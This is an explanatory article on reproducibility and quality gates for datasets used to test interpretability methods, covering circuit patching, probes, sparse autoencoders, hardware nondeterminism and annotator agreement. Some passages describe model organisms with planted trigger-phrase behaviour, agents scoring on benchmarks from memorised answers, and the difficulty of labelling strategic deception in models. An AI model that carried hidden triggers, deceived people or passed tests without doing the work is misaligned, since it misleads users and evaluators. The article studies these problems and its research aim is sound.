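# Reproducibility and quality gates for datasets used to test interpretability methods

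## What test datasets for interpretability contain and what a quality gate is

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Researchers use its methods to make claims about the inside of a network, such as that a certain layer encodes the part of speech of each word, or that two dozen components together pick the right name to finish a sentence. To check whether such claims are credible, they run the method on a test dataset, a collection of prompts, labels, activations or specially built models on which they can score it. A bad method can get a good score on a faulty test dataset, and researchers can't detect the fault from the score alone.

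Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a standard example, keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token and updates that list through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another's. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A fifteen-token sentence produces 138,240 activations, counting one list per token per layer. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them directly, so researchers use interpretability methods.

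### Four families of method

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Probes are usually linear. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses as its baseline a linear probe that scores a text as (1/n) Σ w·x_j, where x_j is the list of activations at token j, w is a list of learned weights and n is the number of tokens. Such scores are hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The probe may have memorised its training words, in which case the score reflects the probe more than the network. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the current consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative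 to a declared control. Even without memorisation, a score of 87.8 shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

Circuit discovery tries to find what a network uses to perform a task. A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out that task, and the standard way to look for one is to swap activations between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones, and measure how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. The Louvre prompt is a counterfactual prompt, which is a prompt changed in one respect so that researchers can swap in its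 activations to measure a component's effect. This comparison doesn't detect components that respond only to what the two prompts share. For example, swapping the activations of a component that responds only to the text being English has no effect on the result, and finding that component would require activations from an Italian translation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises it for rebuilding the activations badly and for using many directions at once. One widely used SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 directions, or features, for a layer whose activations consist of 768 numbers. Language models have labelled these features, but the labels are guesses. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that feature 17,491, whose labels concern encryption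 and security keys, fires on sentences in which John hands somebody the keys.

Auditing tools search for hidden behaviour that nobody has described to the auditor, such as flattering the user or giving wrong answers after a trigger phrase. The auditor may be a person or an AI agent, and may combine conversation with probes, SAEs and other available methods before naming the behaviour. An AI agent, however, may already know the published answer to a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, group by group and with head numbers, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research. An agent with this knowledge could do well on that circuit without running any experiments.

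### What the datasets contain

Circuit discovery requires pairs of prompts. The largest public collection is in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 40,000 sentences about who gave what to whom, about 75,000 sums, 260 multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and some 7,500 school science questions. Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactuals. The giving sentences have a private test set with names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set, so a method can't score higher because it has already seen them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition run on this benchmark. Pairs of prompts about real facts are scarcer because both prompts must have the same number of tokens but different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023) assembled 145 such pairs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation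 Patching in Language Models*.

Probes need texts in which each word or passage is labelled with the property the probe should recover, such as a part of speech. In Belinkov's formal account, a probe's score depends on the probe, the labelled dataset, the network and the network's training data. A low score can therefore result from bad labels or from a network that does not encode the property.

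Neither sort of dataset records what the network is actually doing, which is what researchers most want to know. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data offer no ground truth for an explanation, and that only simulated data offer something resembling one. So researchers also create cases where the answer is known. They generate synthetic data from a known rule, train a network to contain a known mechanism, or train a model organism, which is a language model with a deliberately planted behaviour for auditors to find. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to carry out the giving task through a circuit they had specified, so they could check each method's ranking of the connections against the ones actually in the circuit. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is the expected average for guessing. Randomly drawn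 rankings scored 0.44.

### One prompt pair, from text to score

The giving task is called indirect object identification and comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. To solve the task, it is enough to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

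*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives measured values for a pair of prompts with almost the same wording. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The counterfactual changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Both prompts are fifteen tokens long, counting a start marker, and their positions line up one to one.

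The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". On the clean prompt it is 3.337, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John". On the counterfactual it is −3.202. Now the model processes the counterfactual again, but with the output of one attention head, say head 9 in layer 9, overwritten by the values saved from the clean run. Suppose the difference rises to −1.240. (That figure is invented for illustration, since the tutorial shows the effects of single heads only as a coloured plot.) The head's score is the share of the gap that it closes:

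(patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual) = (−1.240 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202) = 0.30

A score of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A negative score means the swap pushed the model further from "Mary". Researchers repeat the swap for all 144 heads and average each head's score over many pairs.

The choice of counterfactual affects which components a method detects. Zhang and Nanda ran 500 such sentences and counted a head as detected when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. With the swap just described, they detected five heads as helping the model. When they instead left the second "John" alone and replaced the other two names with random ones, they detected three, and only head 9 in layer 9 was on both lists. Neither list is wrong, because changing the repeated name picks out components that track which name is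 the duplicate, while changing the other names picks out components that copy the answer to the output. A dataset that supplies only one kind of counterfactual therefore limits which parts of the circuit a method can find. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) also lists sensitivity to the contrasting inputs as a limitation of circuit discovery.

For a whole circuit the corresponding score is faithfulness, the extent to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues define it as

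f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference between the two competing answers, C is the circuit with everything else in the network overwritten, N is the intact network and ∅ is the network with every component overwritten. Wang and colleagues used the plain difference between model and circuit. Their circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's average of 3.56, or 87% of its performance. That sounds close to settled, except that a smaller, cruder circuit came within 0.1. The cruder one left out backup heads, which take over when the main heads fail, so it went wrong as soon as the experimenters removed the same heads from circuit and model alike. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test: a search for the most damaging removals opened a gap of up to 3.09. High faithfulness is thus compatible with a circuit that lacks important parts.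 Whether fresh sentences would yield the same circuit is a separate matter again.

### What a quality gate is

A quality gate consists of a measurement, a cut-off, and a stated consequence for a dataset that misses the cut-off. Mueller and colleagues apply a similar check to individual examples. Before they test whether a method has located a concept inside a model, they discard every example where the model answers the prompt or any of its counterfactuals incorrectly.

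Most published checks lack one of the parts of a quality gate. The same benchmark advises that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone studies how it does so. It reports accuracies but sets no minimum. No single accuracy cut-off could have produced its selection of circuit results, which includes Llama-3.1 on indirect objects (accuracy 0.71) but leaves out Qwen-2.5 on the easier science questions (accuracy 0.73).

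The way accuracy is measured needs as much care as the cut-off. For GPT-2 small's accuracy at identifying indirect objects, Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, Mueller and colleagues 92%, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi 79.7%. The prompts differ somewhat, and so does the definition of a correct answer. Wang and colleagues count a sentence as correct when the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", while Moghadasi and Ghaderi require "Mary" to be the first word the model writes. A gate set at 90% accuracy would admit the task under the first definition but could reject it under the second.

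Passing a quality gate can show that results repeat, that the labels or planted answers are correct, or that the dataset can distinguish between methods. A dataset can easily have one of these properties without the others, so a gate that tests for one gives no assurance about the rest.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which John gives somebody "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. They regenerated the sentences with five random seeds, and the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%. The SAE feature they had first blamed, which was labelled for encryption, was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five runs. When they removed it, the model got two of the 45 sentences right instead of three. A reliability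 gate therefore has to specify which measurement it covers, because only one of the two findings from these prompts was repeatable.

Validity is the degree to which a measurement measures what researchers say it measures. It requires true answers, but they fall well short of guaranteeing it. Nobody disputes who should receive the keys in those 45 sentences, but a score averaged over all 300 mixes the model's handling of names with its trouble with one noun. The task's users had treated the eight objects as interchangeable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger case involving popular datasets for natural language inference. These datasets ask whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, but models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two.

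A dataset can have correct answers and still be useless for ranking methods. The indirect-object sentences in *MIB* have answers that follow from their templates. *MIB* scores each method by how far its circuits fall from perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best score. On Llama-3.1, three leading methods all score 0.01, against 0.74 for random circuits, so the sentences separate these methods from chance but cannot rank them. On Qwen-2.5, the same three methods score 0.15, 0.02 and 0.01 on this task. Whether a dataset can distinguish between methods therefore depends on both the prompts and the model, and a dataset that passes this gate on one model has to be checked again on the next.

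### How far the methods meet a common standard

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should meet three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances, and predictive if it specifies in advance what the model will do under new conditions. They rate four families of method:

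| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that make their decisions through expert-labelled concepts. The attention row covers explanations read from attention weights. No family has three passes, and only two of the twelve ratings are a plain yes. The ratings are Lee and colleagues' considered judgement, since they give no rule for turning evidence into a rating, and the table has no row for circuit discovery or auditing tools. The table is consistent with *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes its own evaluation framework.

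## What varies when a network is measured twice

In most laboratory sciences, two runs of the same experiment unavoidably differ. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that cortical neurons are noisy, so neuroscientists generally need a denoising model to estimate a cell's firing rate from one trial. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a neuron's spikes can differ even in identical experiments. Drug assays also vary because pipetting errors and the state of the cells change from one well to the next. Researchers usually deal with this variation by repeating the measurement and averaging the results.

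Repeating the measurement doesn't help with a fixed network. Its weights don't change, researchers can read every activation, and the same prompt gives the same activations each time, up to rounding. Running GPT-2 small a hundred times on the sentence about John, Mary and the bag gives a logit difference of 3.337 every time. The standard error of those readings is zero, but it doesn't show how much the logit difference would change on another sentence.

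A useful replicate therefore has to change something. A replicate is a repetition of an experiment in which the researcher draws one stated source of variation afresh, and for a network there are at least seven candidates:

| Source of variation | Does averaging reduce it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding and hardware | Partly | Use one type of GPU throughout, and repeat close results on another |
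| Sample of prompts | Yes | Add prompts |
| Wording of prompts | Yes | Add templates (more prompts per template won't help) |
| Choice of counterfactual | Not usefully | Report each kind separately |
| Random seed of the method | Yes for scores, no for lists of features | Run several seeds and keep what recurs |
| Approximation error in the method | Only the random part | Compute some effects exactly and compare |
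| Training seed of the model | Yes, if the claim covers more than one model | Study several training runs |

### Rounding, hardware and code

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with 1.00012 stored in three formats.

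GPUs split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. The order of addition is typically fixed on a single device, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two GPU designs may split the same sum differently. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order can also change on one device when the number of other prompts in the batch changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the resulting difference is usually a few units in the last stored digit. This rarely changes the model's next word unless two words are almost tied, but one changed word can change the rest of the text.

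So rounding is negligible for a single logit difference, but not when a method trains something on the activations or applies a cut-off to them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models that are inactive on the benchmark's prompts and activate only when an experimenter's intervention pushes the network outside its normal range. They then tested how well several detectors identify interventions that produce the right answer only through a planted pathway. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

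They reran one GPT-2 configuration on another GPU with the same code, settings and seed. Their own detector fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Two other detectors had scored almost the same on the first GPU, but one fell from 0.73 to 0.63 and the other from 0.72 to 0.51, leaving a clear gap between them.

The detectors were only part of the problem, because changing the GPU also changed the test dataset. On the first GPU, 246 of 1,024 successful interventions depended on a planted pathway, compared with 66 of 853 on the second. Liu and Chen attribute the differences to matrix decompositions and trained intervention directions that came out differently, and those directions generate some of the test cases. When the detectors instead had to flag every intervention that a planted pathway dominated, successful or not, no score moved by more than 0.05. This is one rerun of one configuration, so 0.21 is an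 example of a possible shift, not an estimate of the typical one. Liu and Chen therefore report only averages over many configurations.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, had to withdraw a finding because repeated measurements varied. They link SAE features from two layers of Qwen3-1.7B when the features fire on the same texts, and keep the 10,000 strongest links. They then compare the resulting graphs before and after further training using the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. Graphs rebuilt on the same GPU architecture match bit for bit. Rebuilding them on another architecture changes the index by about as much as retraining the model with a new seed.

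The study's first version built most of the trained models' graphs on a different GPU architecture from the base model's. The models came from four runs of preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The study counted how many runs had graphs further from the base model's than any two runs' graphs were from each other. The counts were 0, 2 and 4 at 12, 29 and 60 training steps, so the effect seemed to grow with training. When every graph was built on one architecture, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and the trend disappeared. The study now compares only graphs built on the same architecture and logs the GPU and library versions for each.

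Such differences can be measured only if the code runs. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that re-executes interpretability studies and marks them against a checklist. They tested it on 30 studies. An AI research agent wrote 20 of these, ten replications of known results and ten open-ended projects, and the other ten were repositories by human researchers. Over 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure.

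Two thirds of the studies behind that figure were machine-written, so it isn't a failure rate for the published literature. A checklist item counted as failed if any of three automated runs failed it, and the reproducibility items include redundant code as well as broken code. Many of the errors were missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and the research agent had fixed some of these errors a few lines later.

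Other failures directly affect results. In one machine-written study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms, the reported correlation was 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had silently scored only the first 20 examples. A human-written repository on erasing concepts from models lacked the code for its probes and robustness tests. Three human experts applied the same checklists, one to each study, and agreed with the agent more than 80% of the time. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures that the humans found, and 51 that they missed.

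### Prompts and their wording

When hardware and code are fixed, the prompts are often the largest remaining source of variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's importance as an average over a population of inputs, which researchers can only estimate from a sample. To see how much the inputs matter, they measured the exact effects of single connections in GPT-2 small by swapping activations one connection and one prompt at a time.

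The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, was often close to 0.5 across prompts. With a CV of 0.5, a connection with an average effect of 1.0 would commonly have an effect of 0.5 on one sentence and 1.5 on another.

Repeating the swap on the same prompt would return the same number, so this variation isn't noise in the neuroscientist's sense. The connection matters more in some sentences than in others, much as GPT-2 small handles most objects in the giving task but fails on "the keys". Averaging estimates the mean effect well but hides the differences between sentences, which may be more interesting.

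Averaging also works more slowly than the number of prompts suggests, because prompts come in families. Suppose every score is the sum of an overall mean, a shift common to all prompts from the same template, and a shift particular to that prompt. If a researcher averages n prompts spread evenly over t templates, standard sampling theory gives

Var(average) = σ_p² / n + σ_t² / t

where σ_p is the spread between prompts within a template and σ_t is the spread between templates. More prompts reduce only the first term.

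In an example with invented numbers, the prompt spread is 0.5 of the mean, the template spread is 0.3 of the mean, and there are 4 templates. With 100 prompts, the variance is 0.25/100 + 0.09/4 = 0.025, so the standard error, which is its square root, is 15.8% of the mean. Using 10,000 prompts takes a hundred times the computation and reduces the standard error only to 15.0%.

A researcher who treated the 10,000 prompts as independent would report an error well under 1%. The true error would fall to about 8% with 15 templates, the number Wang and colleagues used for the giving task, and to 5% with 40 templates and only 1,000 prompts. So the size of a collection such as *MIB* is a poor guide to its precision unless users also know how many templates produced its prompts.

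The formula assumes that the templates are a random draw from the wordings the claim covers. In practice, one person often writes them all in one sitting, and they resemble each other, so the true error is probably larger. If the claim concerns only those four templates, the second term drops out. Wording doesn't always matter this much. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts changed whole circuits less than resampling the data did.

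Changing the counterfactual is different because it changes what the experiment measures. Zhang and Nanda's two kinds of counterfactual produced largely different lists of heads, and an average of the two lists would not describe either experiment. The strength of the change also matters. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the network's input), at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The set of important components changed as the amplitude grew, and the overlap between the circuits they found was most erratic near 0.2. They recommend testing a range of amplitudes and reporting how the results change.

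### Approximations and random seeds

Measuring exact effects takes a lot of compute, since each connection needs its own passes through the network for every prompt. Most researchers instead use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all connections at once. For each connection, EAP multiplies the difference between the clean and counterfactual activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the connection's activations change slightly. But swapping in the counterfactual activations is more than a slight change, so the estimate is inaccurate when that rate doesn't stay constant between the clean and counterfactual activations.

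Méloux and colleagues found that with edge attribution patching (EAP), the coefficient of variation (CV) across prompts often exceeded 1. Estimating the mean effect to within 5% takes 100 prompts from a single template at a CV of 0.5, and 400 at a CV of 1. EAP's estimates were also generally smaller on average than the exact effects, and adding prompts does not correct this.

The only real way to check the approximation is to compute the scores of some connections exactly and compare. This was feasible only for GPT-2 small, on two tasks, so the size of the error in larger models is still unknown. The results do show that unstable scores for single connections contribute to unstable circuits.

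Some methods are also random themselves. SAE training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds. Frequent features with a clear meaning are more likely to stay the same than rare ones.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in a second SAE fell as the dictionary grew, from 91.8% for a dictionary of 512 to 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, though the largest SAE also used twice as many features at a time. The number of matches still rose from 470 to 17,856, so the largest dictionary contained far more repeatable features than the smallest. It also contained thousands of features without a match, which should not be used to support a claim.

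Researchers can average a score over seeds, but not a list of features. They can instead train several SAEs and keep the features that recur.

The result of a random baseline can depend on its seed. To show that a set of attention heads matters, researchers often remove the same number of random heads from the same layers and check that this has little effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeats this control with eight further seeds on models of about a billion parameters. In OLMo 1B the results stayed within about one percentage point, so one seed would have been enough. In Pythia 1B the result depended mostly on which random heads were removed. The paper recommends at least five seeds whenever a random control has a large or unexpected effect. This is sensible, but it can miss a control that looks harmless only because of a lucky seed.

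### Structure that repeats perfectly

All the replicates so far work by changing something and watching what moves. They can't expose a misleading pattern that stays put.

Language models commonly have massive activations, which are enormous values in a few activation dimensions, often at the first token of the text. They are hard to eliminate by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer, meant to make massive activations unnecessary, but they still formed inside that channel during training.

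Their effect on scores can be drastic. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction. Researchers usually grade an SAE by the share of variance it fails to explain, and that share splits into two parts:

U_total = w · U_main + (1 − w) · U_rest

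Here w is the share of all variance that lies along the main direction, U_total is the unexplained share of all variance, and U_main and U_rest are the unexplained shares along that direction and outside it. An SAE rebuilds the main direction almost perfectly, so U_main is close to zero and U_rest is about U_total / (1 − w). In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The total score therefore understated the error that matters, which is the error outside the main direction, by a factor of about 890. Retraining with new seeds would not have revealed this, because the new SAEs would also have rebuilt the main direction almost perfectly and scored just as well.

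With a new seed, the features that mattered most to GPT-2's predictions were also harder to find again than features picked at random, though one would expect them to be the easiest. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions suffered when they removed each one. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

An SAE can rebuild the main direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. These solutions score equally well under the usual training objective, so different seeds produce different sets of features. When the SAE uses several features, removing one leaves the other components of the rest uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed feature look important.

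Subtracting the main direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards fixes this. In the affected models, it raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving out the first token is simpler but works only for some models. It cut the main direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Ordinary features also interfere with each other, on a smaller scale. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them share dimensions, which is called superposition. Mineault and colleagues cite work suggesting that this makes representations in artificial networks more tangled than those in brains. Features that share dimensions have correlated directions, so a reading of one feature also picks up a fixed proportion of the other's activity.

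Suppose the direction for formal language and the direction for legal topics have a cosine of 0.3. A text that scores 10 on legal topics then adds 3 to the formality reading, even if the text is casual. This extra 3 appears on every pass and on every GPU, and adding more legal texts makes it look better established. A dataset that includes casual legal texts and formal texts about football would expose it, because the two properties would vary independently.

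Comparison with a suitable baseline can serve the same purpose. In the feature graphs of Chen and colleagues, 1% of the active features in the later layer receive 42.7% of the total link weight. This concentration appears both in the model trained by reinforcement learning and in the base model, which had none, and the two models share nearly all of their central features. Someone who examined only the trained model would find the concentration in run after run and might well attribute it to reinforcement learning.

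### From one training run to the next

The discussion so far concerns a single trained model. The training seed is a source of error only if a claim extends beyond that model. An auditor who wants to know whether one particular model hides a behaviour doesn't need to test models trained from other seeds. But if a researcher writes that language models identify indirect objects in a certain way, the claim covers models that nobody has measured, and the result may differ between seeds.

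Retraining can change a network's internals substantially. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 900 function-calling examples and repeated the training with only the seed changed. With distance measured as one minus the Jaccard index, the trained models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. A study that compared the base model with a single trained model, as is common, would attribute the whole difference to the training recipe. The recipe had a clearly larger effect than the seed here, but the two effects were about the same size for preference training.

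The same authors prove a limit on what a few reruns can establish. If fine-tuning changed the graph no more than a new seed does, the base model would be just one more run, and any of the k + 1 models could have been the odd one out. So even when all k trained models lie further from the base than from each other, the p-value can't be guaranteed to fall below 1/(k + 1), however large the gap. With four reruns, that limit is 0.2. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes 19 reruns, which few groups will pay for. Chen and colleagues rely on the size of the effect and on repeating the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

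To test whether a finding holds in another model, researchers must first decide what counts as the same finding. Trott (2025) proposes five axes for this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The minimum is functional, meaning that some component in each model does the same job. The components may also emerge at the same point in training (developmental), sit at a similar depth (positional), connect to the same kinds of components (relational), or occupy a similar region of weight space (configurational). A finding can generalise along only some of these axes.

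Trott tested two of the axes on a very simple component, attention heads that attend to the previous token. The models were nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models released with their training history. In all four sizes, the heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their development curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

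The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so a gate that requires head 9 in layer 9 to do the same job in every seed would reject findings that hold when heads are matched by function. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) fits the same pattern at a larger scale, since its four small models, trained from different seeds, share their overall internal organisation but differ in its finer branches. However, Trott's evidence covers only where the heads attend, so it doesn't establish that they have the same effect on the output.

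In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested effects across different models, a much greater difference than a change of seed. They took 11 models from five families and used unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map between the activations of each pair. They then used the maps to transfer a direction that makes a model refuse requests. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%. Random directions reached at most 1%.

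The shortfall came from the prompts used to build the map, though the first figure alone would have suggested that refusal works quite differently in different models. A failure to generalise can thus be a fault of the dataset. The result covers only single directions and a linear probe, and nobody knows yet whether circuits or SAE features would carry over as well.

Trott concedes that most claims about generality can't be tested in practice, because developers rarely release more than one seed of a model. Trott adds that the available models were never a representative sample, since research and commercial interests determine which models exist. But a claim isn't any safer because it is hard to check. Trott also points out that Pythia and OLMo 2 are available now, and that a study of position doesn't need training checkpoints.

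The reply is right, but it covers only small models. The largest Pythia model in Trott's comparison has 410 million parameters, and even within that range the larger models formed their attention heads earlier and more sharply. For a model a hundred times that size, a researcher can report the result of one training run but has very little basis for saying how another would differ.

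## Checking that the labels are true

None of these replicates can expose a wrong label. If a dataset labels an honest sentence as a lie, the label stays the same on every GPU and for every training seed, and a method that classifies the sentence correctly is scored as wrong each time. Someone has to check the labels separately. Fields in which people sort texts or pictures into categories have a standard routine for this, but it covers only part of what interpretability needs.

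### Agreement between coders

Two or more people, called coders, label the same items independently, and a researcher measures how much they agree. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure when one label is far more common than the others. *RedactionBench* (2026), for example, concerns removing sensitive words from documents. Most words in a document are harmless, so a coder who labels every word "safe" without reading will match a careful coder most of the time.

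Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for such chance agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff, in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard measure because the many rival coefficients left researchers unsure which to use. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement the researcher observes and D_e is the disagreement to expect if the same labels were dealt out at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. With two coders and two possible labels, D_o is the share of items on which the coders differ, and

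D_e = 2 · n₀ · n₁ / (n(n − 1))

where n₀ and n₁ count how often the coders used each label and n is the total.

Suppose two coders read 100 transcripts and disagree on six. If they agree on 47 lies and 47 honest transcripts, D_e is 0.503 and alpha is 0.88. If they agree on two lies and 92 honest transcripts, D_e is 0.095 and alpha drops to 0.37, although the coders still agree on 94% of the transcripts. The low value is appropriate, because the coders agreed on only two of the eight transcripts that either of them called a lie.

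Researchers customarily draw firm conclusions only when alpha is at least 0.800, and tentative ones when it is at least 0.667. These thresholds are largely arbitrary. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) reports that Krippendorff stipulated 0.667 as the "lowest conceivable limit". It also describes a set of translations that agreed acceptably well but had an alpha of 0.35, and notes that Krippendorff did not expect the guideline to extend that far. The guide to the *krippendorffsalpha* software package (2021) calls anything between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial" agreement, which includes values such as 0.65 that are too low for even tentative conclusions under the customary thresholds. The guide suggests that the right threshold may depend on the context.

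The number of items matters too. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, gives 139 codings as the minimum for establishing an alpha of 0.800 at the 5% significance level, assuming two coders and four equally common labels.

This is a complete quality gate, but it tests only reliability. Alpha measures how much coders agree with each other, not whether their labels are true, so two coders who follow the same mistaken instruction get a perfect score. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.91 for an ensemble of five judges, well above the stricter cut-off. This is good evidence that the five judges apply the rating scale alike, but it doesn't show whether they all share a bias.

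Shared mistakes are a particular worry when the coders are language models, because the models learn from much the same text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that models developed in China often make false statements on politically sensitive topics, and that other models developed there would not flag those statements. A panel of such models could reach an alpha close to 1 while passing the same false statements. Running one judge model twice is even less informative, because with random sampling switched off the two sets of labels are almost guaranteed to match.

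### What a lie label claims

An annotator can label parts of speech by reading a sentence, but can't identify a lie that way, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Two models can give the same false answer, word for word, even if only one of them is lying. Anyone who tests a lie detector on activations therefore needs labels that record whether the model believed what it said, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

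In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. They find three recurring problems with existing examples.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden misleads its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may also have learned only a reflex. To tell reflex from strategy, a researcher has to vary what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably not reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

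A model may also be playing a part. One prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether anyone has breached a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unflinching eyes, as a novelist would. Under MASK's rules, this response counts as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model treated the scene as real. When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones called most MASK settings unrealistic. The researchers concede that the question itself may have made the models more likely to give that answer.

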